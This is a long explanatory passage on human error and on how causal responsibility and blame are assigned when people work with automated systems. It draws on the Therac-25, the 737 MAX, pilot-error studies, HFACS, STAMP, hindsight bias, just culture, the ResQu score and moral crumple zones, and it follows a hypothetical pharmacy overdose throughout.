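In February 1987, the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective and asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop using it for routine treatment. The agency had concluded that software alone could not keep patients safe. AECL's final plan, in July, added hardware that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and an independent device to report the turntable's position. The plan also required operators to re-enter the settings before resuming treatment after a dose-measurement fault. An FDA official admitted that other software errors might remain, but was confident that the new safeguards would prevent catastrophic results.

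When the accidents happened, American law required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report injuries from medical devices. Congress extended the duty to health-care facilities in 1990, and it remains in force in 2026. Thirty years after the accidents, however, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaced hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants.

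The FAA lifted its grounding order on the 737 MAX in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS, and American passenger flights resumed in late December. The FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, repeated activation and excessive control over the stabilizer among the problems it reviewed. According to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, the new version activates only if both sensors agree. It responds only once to a false reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

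The NTSB had asked for broader changes. It wanted manufacturers of all large airliners to consider every alert that might accompany a failure before assuming that pilots would respond correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop reliable ways to test such assumptions, and to require displays that help pilots see which action is most urgent.

Congress addressed part of this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can operate safety-critical controls without a command from the crew, including how those systems can fail. For critical features of an airliner's design, the FAA must also review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour before letting the manufacturer certify its own compliance.

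## How human-factors research classifies errors and finds their causes

Manufacturers had reason to test their assumptions about operators long before the 737 MAX. In late 1945 the psychologist Paul Fitts and Captain Richard Jones, at an American military laboratory in Ohio, began asking pilots about their mistakes in reading instruments. They assumed from the start that many of these mistakes, which accident reports called "pilot error", came from the design of the instruments. They published their results in the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947).

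### What pilots misread

Fitts and Jones interviewed 50 pilots one at a time and another 50 in groups, and collected written forms from many more. Each pilot described, anonymously, an error that he had made or had watched someone else make. The two men sorted the 270 usable accounts into nine types:

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading an instrument that needs several turns or pointers | 18% | Altitude wrong by 1,000 feet |
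| Reversing an indication | 17% | Steepening a bank while trying to level the wings |
| Misunderstanding a signal | 14% | Taking a hand movement as an order to retract the wheels |
| Being unable to see the markings properly | 14% | Dirt, poor lighting or worn numbers |
| Confusing instruments | 13% | Reading a pressure gauge as the engine-speed gauge |
| Trusting an instrument that is not working | 9% | Following a failed artificial horizon |
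| Misreading a scale | 6% | Taking "8" on a compass as 8 degrees, not 80 |
| Illusions | 5% | Bodily sensations that contradict the instruments |
| Forgetting to look | 4% | Taking off without checking the fuel |

The most common error, reported in 36 accounts, was misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. The instrument covered about 40,000 feet in steps of 20 feet, with three pointers on one small dial. Most of the pilots who misread it thought they were higher than they were. One pilot, practising night landings in a B-29 bomber, flew the whole approach 1,000 feet too low and hit the ground short of the runway. The aircraft bounced, and he managed to land it.

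Fitts and Jones concluded that these errors were not confined to any group of pilots or level of experience, and that better instruments could eliminate most of them. The pilot in command had made 125 of the errors, so they were not just beginners' mistakes. But nobody had counted the flights without errors, so the accounts can't show whether experienced pilots erred less often than cadets. The accounts also exclude pilots who died after misreading an altimeter. Only 187 of the 524 returned forms contained an instrument error, a much lower proportion than for errors in using controls. Fitts and Jones thought that pilots might make fewer instrument errors, or might often fail to notice or remember them.

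Their colleague Walter Grether found stronger evidence that the altimeter was to blame. By his account in *50 Years of Human Engineering* (Green, Self and Ellifritt, 1995), he tested nine altitude displays on students and pilots. They read the standard altimeter slowly and often wrongly, and their most common error was to read it 1,000 feet too high. They made almost no errors with a display that combined a single pointer and a row of digits.

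Engineers nevertheless kept the old altimeter for about 20 more years because its mechanism was reliable, and a broken altimeter can also cause fatal crashes. They replaced it when air traffic control needed altimeters that could transmit their readings automatically. During those 20 years, pilots who misread the dial were making an error that designers knew how to prevent.

### Two levers side by side

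Fitts and Jones also collected 460 errors in using cockpit controls. According to Walsh's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, they found that practically all pilots sometimes made such errors, whatever their skill. *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a newspaper report that appears to describe the same study, attributes half the errors to operating the wrong control. Confusing the wing flaps with the wheels accounted for one error in eight. Despite the headline, the accident investigator quoted in the report wanted standard cockpits as well as more training.

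The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis had already studied confusion between flap and wheel controls in 1943. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) describes how crews of three types of aircraft, including the B-17 bomber, often retracted the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. Chapanis noticed that the two controls were side by side and identical or nearly identical. On the C-47 transport, the controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake. He had a small rubber-tyred wheel attached to the wheel control and a wedge to the flap control, and crews of the modified aircraft stopped confusing them.

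Roscoe wrote largely from recollection, so "never" and "stopped" may be slight exaggerations. But carelessness is a hard way to explain the difference from the C-47, because the careless crews would all have to have been flying the other aircraft. Chapanis later took the same approach to hospitals. The Association for Psychological Science's *Alphonse Chapanis* describes a 1960 study in which he and a colleague traced medication errors to badly designed prescription labels and doctors' illegible handwriting.

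*Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) describes a study that adapted the original questions for drivers and computer users. The 1947 categories for control errors fitted these groups well, but those for instrument errors were harder to apply.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Fitts and Jones classified errors mostly by what the pilot misread or mishandled, while James Reason, the psychologist behind the Swiss cheese model, classified them by what went wrong in the person's thinking. In *Understanding adverse events*, Reason (1995) distinguishes failures to carry out a plan from failures in the plan itself. A slip is an action that does not go as intended, usually because the person's attention was elsewhere. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as leaving out a step. A mistake is an action that goes as intended but follows a wrong plan. A violation is a deliberate departure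 from a rule, usually without any wish to cause harm.

Reason argued that these types need different methods of prevention. In the pharmacy, they also direct attention to different people:

| Type | Example | Likely remedy | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The pharmacist means to press hold but presses approve | Move the buttons apart | The company |
| Lapse | She holds a dose to phone the doctor, then forgets about it | A list of unresolved holds, and fewer interruptions | The company and the hospital |
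| Mistake | She approves a dose because she believes it suits the patient | Show the weight, or improve her training if she lacks knowledge | The company or the hospital |
| Violation | She skips a required check | Make the rule workable, then enforce it | The hospital first, then the pharmacist |

Telling people to be careful does little to prevent slips, because they already intended to do the right thing, and more teaching doesn't help either. In *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital*, 34 junior doctors described 105 of their own errors. Slips were the most common type, followed by violations, whereas a course on drugs would have addressed mainly the mistakes. The ranking depends on what the doctors noticed, remembered and were willing to admit, which may be why lapses ranked low.

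The pharmacist's approval of 660 milligrams was a mistake, because she pressed the button she meant to press. If the hospital had a written rule that pharmacists must open every patient's record, her approval would also be a violation, and would look much worse in a report, even though she had no time to follow the rule. Real errors can also fit more than one type, as some did in *Prescribing errors by junior doctors*. An investigator who has to choose one label for such an error may therefore also be choosing whom to blame.

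Designers make all four kinds of error too. A programmer can mistype a number or forget a test. The manager who released the dosing program despite the tester's warning either misjudged the danger or broke a company rule, and which one it was affects how much the manager is to blame.

### From "user error" to "use error"

Makers of medical devices long described many accidents as "user error", a term that suggests the user was to blame. In 1995 William Hyman proposed "use error" instead, in an editorial for a trade magazine. IEC 62366, the international standard on the usability of medical devices, adopted the new term for an act or omission that produces a different result from the one the maker intended or the user expected. According to an annex to the standard, carelessness is a much less common cause of such errors than a poorly designed interface.

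The new term matters mainly because of the duties attached to it. A maker following IEC 62366 has to establish who will use the device and under what conditions, work out which use errors could cause harm, and design the interface to reduce those risks. It must then gather evidence from the finished design that people can use the device safely. The standard limits the maker's responsibility by treating deliberate misuse as "abnormal use" if the maker could not reasonably have controlled the risk through the interface.

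In guidance issued in 2016, the FDA calls this final test human factors validation. The maker identifies critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. At least 15 people from each distinct group of users then perform these tasks under realistic conditions, and the testers ask them about every error and near miss. If the interface contributed to a serious problem, the FDA generally prefers a design change to another warning or more training. These are recommendations, so a maker may use another method that it can justify.

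Fifteen people are enough to expose common problems but not rare ones. If each person has a 10% chance of making a certain error, the chance that at least one of the 15 makes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. For an error that one person in 100 makes, the chance is only 14%. The test therefore works best when the testers count failures and also ask why someone hesitated or nearly made an error.

The conditions of the test matter as much as the number of people. Suppose the company gave 15 pharmacists a queue containing one patient whose weight was in pounds. With ten minutes for each prescription, most might open the record and catch the overdose. With one minute, most would probably approve the overdose. The company would then learn that its screen was unsafe at that pace, but it would know to test that pace only if it had asked its customers how fast their pharmacists worked. Boeing's simulator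 tests for the 737 MAX were unrealistic in a similar way.

A validated interface can also become unsafe after the sale. If the company had tested its program with weights in kilograms and told hospitals to supply them that way, the fault would lie partly with whoever connected it to records in pounds. IEC 62366 counts maintenance and service staff as users, along with clinicians, so the company should have considered that person's likely errors too.

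### Coding the unsafe act

Usability testing takes place before an accident. After one, investigators have to choose where to start and how far back to trace the causes, and their method affects whose errors they find.

One widely used method is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell based on Reason's Swiss cheese model. The investigator first classifies the unsafe act as a decision error, a skill-based error, a perceptual error or a violation. The investigator then looks for preconditions, such as tiredness or poor equipment, then for failures of supervision, and finally for organisational influences, such as budgets or procedures.

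Ko, Hsieh and Huang (2023), in *Human Error Analysis and Modeling of Medication-Related Adverse Events in Taiwan*, used HFACS to analyse 37 medication errors and near misses. They trained seven experienced nurses and pharmacists from one hospital to do the coding. The coders traced 248 paths between unsafe acts and the organisation. The most frequent factors at the four HFACS levels were decision errors, physical or mental limitations, a failure to correct problems, and organisational processes.

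As these counts show, a hospital that codes all of its accidents in the same way with HFACS can see which factors recur. The counts are weaker evidence about causes, because the coders recorded at least two complete paths for each event, so every event had an organisational factor. In *Tackling medication errors*, a group of specialists using Reason's framework classed only 30 of 89 cases as system-level errors, 17 of them because of missing, deficient or outdated equipment. This lower share may be due more to the difference in methods than to differences between the hospitals.

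In the pharmacist's case, an HFACS coder would probably record a decision error, with the screen and the time pressure as preconditions. The coder would classify the pace of the queue as a failure of supervision, and the hospital's staffing or its purchase of the program as an organisational influence. This is much better than ending the analysis at the pharmacist's approval. But the four levels describe the pharmacist's own organisation, and the manager who ignored the tester's warning worked for another company. Some later versions of HFACS add a fifth level for outside influences. Without that level, the coder might record that the screen was badly designed but not ask who designed it.

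### Asking why it made sense

David Woods and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker start from the principle that people usually do what seems reasonable to them at the time. Investigators using their approach reconstruct what the person knew, what the person was trying to achieve and where their attention was. If the action still looks senseless, the investigators have probably not yet understood the situation.

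In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) connect this with the difference between "work-as-imagined", which is how managers and designers think people do a job, and "work-as-done", which is how people actually do it. One of their examples is Richard Cook and David Woods's study of a new monitoring system for heart operations. Staff had to reconfigure the display before every operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, and this became so routine that they called the result the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that systems work largely because people make such adjustments, so an organisation that treats all departures from procedure as errors will suppress adjustments it needs.

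At the hospital, the imagined job is to check each dose, but the pharmacist has only a minute, so her actual job is to look for doses that stand out. An investigator would ask what she looked at on the screen, how often the program had been right, and what happened to pharmacists who held too many prescriptions. If she had approved thousands of correct doses and her supervisor had complained about delays, those circumstances would be enough to explain her approval.

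Investigators should also ask why the designers' decisions made sense to them. The manager may have released the program because the tester had marked the warning as minor. But a decision can make sense to the person who made it and still be unacceptable. A manager who released the program to earn a bonus, knowing that the fault could injure patients, also acted for understandable reasons. This approach explains behaviour well, but judging behaviour requires another standard. The approach also relies heavily on interviews, and after an accident people can forget their reasons or make them sound better than they were.

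### Looking for missing constraints

Nancy Leveson, who reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents, developed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a problem of control. The investigator first states the constraints that should have prevented the harm, so the method does not need an unsafe act as its starting point. For each constraint, the investigator then identifies the people, programs and organisations that should have enforced it, and finds out why they did not.

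Anyone or anything that controls a process needs a model of it and feedback to keep the model accurate. A thermostat's model is little more than the current temperature, while a pharmacist's includes her beliefs about the patient, the drug and the program. Control fails when the model is wrong, even if every part works as its designer intended.

In the pharmacy, the missing constraint is that no dose may reach a patient unless the program knows the units of the weight. Several models were wrong at once:

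- The program contained a patient weighing 132 kilograms.
- The pharmacist believed that the program had the right weight.
- The company assumed that hospitals would supply kilograms.
- The hospital assumed that the program would recognise its records.

The feedback that could have corrected them was missing or had no effect. The screen did not show the weight, nobody reviewed the average weight of the hospital's patients, and the tester's warning did not lead to a change. The most direct remedy is to make the record system send the unit with every number and make the program reject any weight that lacks a unit.

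STAMP includes the company without adding a level, and it draws attention to the connection between the two organisations, which neither fully controlled. It takes longer than filling in a list of codes, and its results are harder to count. It also doesn't settle who deserves blame. A constraint can be obvious once someone has written it down after an accident, but that doesn't show whether the company should have thought of it earlier.

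### Hindsight and the substitution test

Every investigator of an error already knows the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how much that knowledge matters. He gave people a short account of fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He told some readers nothing more, and told each of the others that one of the four had happened. Then he asked everyone to judge from the account how likely each outcome had been.

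Readers who did not know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about one in three, while those who thought the British had won put it at more than one in two. Readers also judged the other outcomes more likely when they believed those outcomes had happened. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

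The severity of an outcome also affects how professionals judge each other's work. In 1991 the anaesthetist Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When Caplan's team changed an injury from temporary to permanent, the share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

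The 660 milligrams on the pharmacist's screen was one of about 480 doses in an eight-hour shift, though after the overdose it looks like a clue. The investigator should also judge the tester's warning in context. The manager has little excuse if it was the only safety warning in the file, but if it was one of 300, all marked as urgent, the investigator should read the other 299 before deciding how clear the danger was.

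The substitution test is a way to limit this bias. Neil Johnston, an aviation psychologist, proposed it in the 1990s, and Reason adopted it. The investigator imagines someone with similar training and experience in the same situation, with the same information. If this substitute would probably have done the same, blaming the individual is unfair and unlikely to prevent the next accident.

An investigator can imagine a substitute as wise as they like, so it's better to test real people. The hospital could put the same prescription into the queues of ten pharmacists on a training system without telling them about the accident. The experiment with 747 pilots came close to such a test, and nearly all of them followed the false airspeed. Fitts and Jones's accounts from pilots of every level of experience are rougher evidence of the same kind.

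The substitution test has two weaknesses. A whole profession can have bad habits, so an error that anyone would have made can sometimes still be careless. The result also depends on what the investigator holds constant. If the substitute works under the same one-minute limit, the pharmacist passes easily. It is less clear whether a similar pharmacist would have complained about the limit months earlier. The investigator should also apply the test to the hospital manager who set the limit.

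### Carelessness and "just culture"

Some critics say this is a theory of excuses. If a bad screen explains the pharmacist's error, and a deadline explains the screen, then nobody seems to be at fault. The chain of causes also has no natural end. The deadline came from a contract, the contract from the hospital's budget, and the budget from the government and its voters.

Some people in patient safety share the first complaint. In 2009 the physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued that hospitals had taken "no blame" too far. For example, they said that a doctor who keeps failing to clean their hands deserves a penalty if the hospital has provided the means, explained the rule and made it practical to follow. This is consistent with the substitution test, because the doctor's colleagues do clean their hands in the same conditions.

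Reason himself worried in the 1990s that investigators had followed the chain of causes too far back. A distant cause such as a national budget affects thousands of hospitals, most of which have no such accident, so it explains little about this one. The engineer Jens Rasmussen noticed that investigators stop when they reach a cause they know how to fix. This is sensible for prevention but a poor guide to blame, because the operator is often the easiest person to retrain. The conditions of control and knowledge give a better stopping point for blame. The hospital manager could change the pace of the queue and find out how it affected checking, while a voter could do neither.

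The usual answer to the charge of excusing carelessness is a "just culture", in which staff can report errors without fear of punishment unless they acted recklessly or meant to do harm. European Union rules on reporting aviation incidents, adopted in 2014, apply this idea by protecting people whose actions were in keeping with their experience and training, but not those responsible for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, proposed a version for hospitals in which managers console staff who make a simple error, coach those who have drifted into a risky habit, and punish those who knowingly take an unjustifiable risk.

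Under Marx's scheme, the pharmacist needs consoling, or at most coaching. If she had approved the entire queue without looking at it, to go home early, the hospital could fairly punish her. The company would still have to fix its screen, because the next pharmacist would face the same one. *To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000), an influential American report on medical errors, argues more generally that blame leaves the other causes of an error in place, so the error is likely to happen again.

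Dekker raises the harder problem of who decides what counts as reckless. In a hospital, it is often a manager, who may have set the pace that made the checking impossible. Such a manager has an interest in finding that the pharmacist took a risk rather than that the hospital imposed one. An independent panel that includes working pharmacists would be fairer, particularly if its members first judged her approval without knowing that the patient had been harmed. The panel would also need the power to ask about the company's decisions, which a hospital's disciplinary rules do not give it.

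## Measuring how much of an outcome the operator caused

A panel judging the pharmacist's approval would want to know how much her checking normally affects what patients receive. If her decisions nearly always follow the program's advice, the hospital would get almost the same results without her. Douer and Meyer's responsibility quantification model (ResQu) uses a score from 0 to 1 to measure the operator's average causal contribution over many decisions. Their example was an autonomous weapon with a human operator, but the method works for anyone who decides with a machine's help.

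### From uncertainty to a score

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has 0.08 bits, because the result is easy to predict, and a coin with two heads has none. Entropy is the negative of the sum, over all possible results, of each result's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability.

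Suppose the program now advises the pharmacist either to approve or to hold each prescription. Call its advice Y and her choice X. H(X) is the uncertainty about her choice for someone who has not seen the advice, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has. Her score is the ratio of the two:

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

An operator who always does what the program advises scores 0, because seeing the advice removes all uncertainty about what she will do. She scores 1 if the advice doesn't help predict her action at all.

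Now suppose that approve and hold are equally common, and that she follows either kind of advice 95% of the time. H(X) is one bit, as for a fair coin. Someone who has seen the advice still faces a 5% chance that she will depart from it, so H(X|Y) is −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05), or 0.286 bits. Dividing by one bit gives a score of about 0.29. Other rates work the same way:

| How often she follows the advice | Bits from following | Bits from departing | Score |
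|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.258 | 0.464 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.08 |

The score therefore differs from the percentage of decisions in which she overrules the program. If she overrules it one time in five, she scores 0.72, because even occasional overruling makes her choices much harder to predict.

### The coin-flipper and the careful checker

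A pharmacist who ignored the advice and flipped a coin would score 1, since the program would not influence her decisions. She would also approve half of the dangerous doses and hold half of the safe ones. The score measures how much an operator affects the results, for better or worse.

Suppose the program's advice is wrong 1% of the time, and a careful pharmacist checks every record and overrules the program exactly when it is wrong. She follows the advice 99% of the time, so she scores 0.08. A careless colleague who checks nothing, but presses the wrong button 1% of the time, also scores 0.08. Over 1,000 prescriptions, the careful pharmacist corrects all ten of the program's mistakes, while the careless one probably corrects none and adds about ten of her own.

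The formula gives no score for a pharmacist who approves everything, because her choice has no uncertainty and the formula divides zero by zero. This is a problem because a hospital that sets a pace of one prescription a minute has particular reason to worry about pharmacists approving everything.

If the pharmacist scores 0.08, the other 0.92 is the share of the uncertainty about her choices that the advice removes, not a measure of the designer's contribution. The advice depends on the company's code, but also on the doctors' prescriptions, the hospital's records and the patients themselves. Some of the 0.92 also reflects agreement between the pharmacist and the program. The careful pharmacist would have made the same choices without the advice, but the formula counts only the part of her choices that the advice does not predict. Measuring the company's share would require separate evidence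 about what the company did.

### Ability and priorities

Douer and Meyer also calculated the score for a perfectly rational operator who combines the machine's advice with independent information. When the operator and the designers agree on how bad each kind of error is, the score depends mainly on whether the operator or the machine is better at telling the two kinds of case apart. The operator's score is below 0.2 if the machine is more than twice as good on a standard measure of this ability, and close to 0 if it is three times as good. If the two are equally good, the operator scores between 0.4 and 0.6 when both are accurate, and between 0.6 and 0.8 when both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to the operator's own judgment.

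But an operator can score higher when the operator and the machine's designers disagree about how much each kind of error matters. In one calculation, the machine was three times as good as the operator, who scored below 0.1 when the operator and designers had the same priorities. The score rose to between 0.4 and 0.5 when the operator's and machine's thresholds for acting differed by a factor of more than ten. Similarly, a doctor who worries much less about missed polyps than the designers of a polyp detector did would have good reason to discount some of its marks, even if it detects polyps better than the doctor does.

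### Predictions, behaviour and perceptions

Real operators are not perfectly rational, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the predicted scores with what people did. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors who had to reject defective items. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective ones tended to be longer. For half of the students, the lengths overlapped so much that someone who treated both kinds of error alike could judge at most about 69% of items correctly by eye. For the other half, the limit was about 87%.

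Each student worked with two aids that marked items red or green, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%. The students did 100 trials with each aid, the first 50 of them for practice. They earned a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective item. Afterwards they answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7 about how much they had contributed.

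In a second experiment, 30 students inspected the harder rectangles with two versions of the more accurate aid. One was set to match the students' priorities. The other was set to give far more weight to catching defects than to avoiding false alarms, so it caught 99.6% of the defects but also marked 65% of the good items red.

| Students' own accuracy | Aid | Predicted score | Measured score | Perceived contribution (1–7) |
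|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Less accurate | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Lower | More accurate | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Higher | Less accurate | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| Higher | More accurate | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |
| Lower (second experiment) | More accurate, same priorities | 0.12 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Lower (second experiment) | More accurate, different priorities | 0.73 | 0.85 | 4.2 |

The predictions were fairly close except when students with poor information used a good aid that shared their priorities. These students should have followed the aid nearly all the time, but they overrated their own ability. Their causal responsibility was more than three times what was predicted, largely because they overruled good advice. In the first experiment, the students and the aid together performed worse than the aid alone.

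Across the six conditions, predicted and measured scores had a correlation of 0.98. The model ranked the conditions well, but two of its predictions were far too low, which is possible even when the correlation is almost perfect. Measured scores also correlated strongly (0.94) with how much the students felt they had contributed. Even so, this feeling depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had actually contributed.

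Most of the students were studying engineering, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. A pharmacist may never hear about a wrong dose, so she would have less chance to find out how good the program is or how much she adds to it.

### A false alarm at a dairy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that one of the factory's 30 milk containers is empty, an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty. If the operator presses the button then, the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can instead walk over, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was right.

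The alerts are right 99.975% of the time. Operators thought they could remember with 90% accuracy whether a container still held milk. Even when an operator's memory contradicts an alert, the alert has a 99.8% chance of being right. Climbing the ladder would then cost an average of about 748 shekels, compared with 11 for pressing the button. An operator who wants to minimise losses should therefore always press the button, and so scores 0.

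The researchers described such a loss to five employees. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour before the alert but was away from the control room. The factory's own operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility. The other four (the shift supervisor, finance chief, quality manager and a production worker) put most or all of the responsibility on the operator, and some of them said the operator should have consulted the supervisor. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, and five people can't show how managers in general judge operators.

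The managers did identify an option that the calculation left out, which is a phone call. The score of 0 assumes that the operator can only press the button or climb the ladder, and calling is cheaper than climbing. But the factory gets about 144 of these alerts a day, or nearly 3,900 in a working month, and only one of those is false. Calling about every alert would save money only if each call cost less than about 1.3 shekels. A better solution would be software that records when each container was filled. A full container lasts about four hours, so the software could flag an alert that came half an hour after filling.

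### One event, several answers

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a measure of responsibility for single events. It can be used to assess how much the pharmacist contributed to one particular overdose, which an average score cannot show. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the result to depend on that person's action. An action that did not help cause the result scores 0.

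Suppose three reviewers at the software company vote on whether to release the dosing program, and the majority decides. If they vote two to one for release, either of the two could have stopped it alone. N is 0 for each of them, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, while the reviewer who voted against has 0. If all three vote for release, each reviewer's vote would be decisive only if one of the others switched. N is then 1, and each reviewer's degree is 1/2. The three degrees add to 2 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so they are not shares of a whole. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

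The overdose happened because the unit check was missing, the records were in pounds and the pharmacist approved the dose. Changing any one of these would have prevented it, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The same pharmacist might have a ResQu score of 0.08. Both figures can be right, because her approval was decisive for this patient even though her decisions rarely differ from the program's advice. Douer and Meyer consider the formula for degree of responsibility, 1/(N+1), unsuitable for designing systems because it applies to known actions with a known result. They also point out that a person and a machine usually depend on each other's work, unlike voters, who can replace one another.

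Shares that add up to 1 require a different method. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* uses the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds across every order in which the participants could join the group. In one of its examples, a participant with an 80% chance of being able to stop has a larger share than one with a 40% chance. In the pharmacy case, the company, the hospital and the pharmacist would each get a third, because the overdose needed all three. If the programmer and the manager were counted separately, everyone would get a quarter, so the pharmacist's share would fall although nothing about the overdose had changed.

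### From cause to blame

Blame also depends on what a person knew or should have known, so none of these figures is a share of blame. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations they considered possible beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

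If the pharmacist believed that one dose in 1,000 was dangerous, her degree of blame for the overdose would be 0.001. If she should have known that the weight was in pounds, her degree of blame would be 1. The formula does not determine what she should have known, so it does not resolve the dispute over whether she had time to open the record. Chockler and Halpern also leave out intentions and alternative actions, which they think moral judgments should consider.

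*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for a single event. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the operator, and the other how reasonable the decision was. In one example, a machine's warning implies a 72% chance of danger, but the operator's own observation implies 1%. Combining the two properly gives 8%. The operator dismisses the warning, and the danger turns out to be real. By these measures, the operator supplied 79% of the information, but the decision was fully reasonable given the consequences of each kind of error.

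Nearly everything on the pharmacist's screen came from the program, so she supplied almost none of the information. Approving the dose could also have been reasonable. If one such dose in 1,000 is dangerous and an overdose is 500 times as bad as an unnecessary hold, approving does about half as much harm on average as holding.

However, the reasonableness figure depends on the units of cost, so it is less objective than it looks. In one close case, Douer and Meyer rate the worse of two options as 78% reasonable. Multiplying every cost and benefit by ten, as a change of currency might, would reduce that to about 9%, although the choice would be the same. Their measure is most useful when one option is clearly better, but a formula is hardly necessary in those cases.

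Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that measures based on the Shapley value tend to blame whoever contributes more. In the systems they study, an AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. If the AI wrongly decides a case alone, they hold both it and the designer of the referral rule responsible, even if a person would have made the same mistake, because they think the AI should always consider asking for help. This is a defensible standard for designers, but it is a judgment about what designers owe, not a measurement of what they caused. It also fits the pharmacy badly, because the program there refers every prescription to a person who cannot properly review it.

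### Comparing designs

Douer and Meyer meant the original score mainly for choosing between designs before an accident. A rule that requires a person to approve each decision can look like a safeguard even when the person adds nothing. Their example is a weapons operator in an isolated room who presses a button whenever a light comes on. They expect the same problem with European data-protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means, because an organisation can add a person who just relies on the software. A score near 0 would show designers that the role is nominal, and they could then give the operator better information or different duties, or stop presenting the operator as a safeguard.

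The warning is reliable only if the assumptions behind the score hold. The abilities of the person and the machine must be known and stable, and a long record of their decisions must be typical. A pharmacist who is learning the program or getting tired breaks the assumption of stable ability, though the hospital could recalculate her score at different times. The predicted scores also depend on the operator being rational, knowing how accurate the machine is and having information whose errors are unrelated to the machine's.

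The model also leaves out time, so it can give the same score to a person who must approve every shot and to one who can only veto shots before the weapon fires. The pharmacist's one-minute limit would affect her score only if it changed her accuracy or her choices. Douer and Meyer acknowledge these limits and recommend testing how much the score changes under different assumptions.

A higher score does not necessarily mean a better design, either. In the second student experiment, the aid with different priorities raised the measured score from 0.43 to 0.85, but only about half of the items it marked red were defective. The students contributed more because they had to make up for a poorly suited aid. To compare its present screen with one that shows the patient's weight, the company would have to count how often pharmacists depart from the advice on each screen and how often they are right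 to.

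## Whom people blame when a person and a machine fail together

People who judge the pharmacist after the overdose are unlikely to calculate her causal share first. Most will read a short account of the case, with her name on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that in cases like this, blame tends to fall on the nearest operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and so protects the people inside. An operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology. The idea combines three claims:

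1. The operator had little control over the failure.
2. People blame the operator anyway.
3. This protects the technology, and therefore its makers, from blame.

A case can fit one of these claims without fitting the others. Elish thinks the protection described in the third claim can be accidental. She writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

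One of her main examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. The case fits the first two claims well but the third less well, because the presidential commission on the accident also criticised the plant's management and called for better control rooms.

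The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, fits the first claim less well. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. For more than a minute the crew could still have recovered by lowering the nose. They had control of the aircraft but were badly placed to use it. The stall warning stopped when the nose was extremely high and sounded again when a pilot lowered it, so the right action seemed to make things worse.

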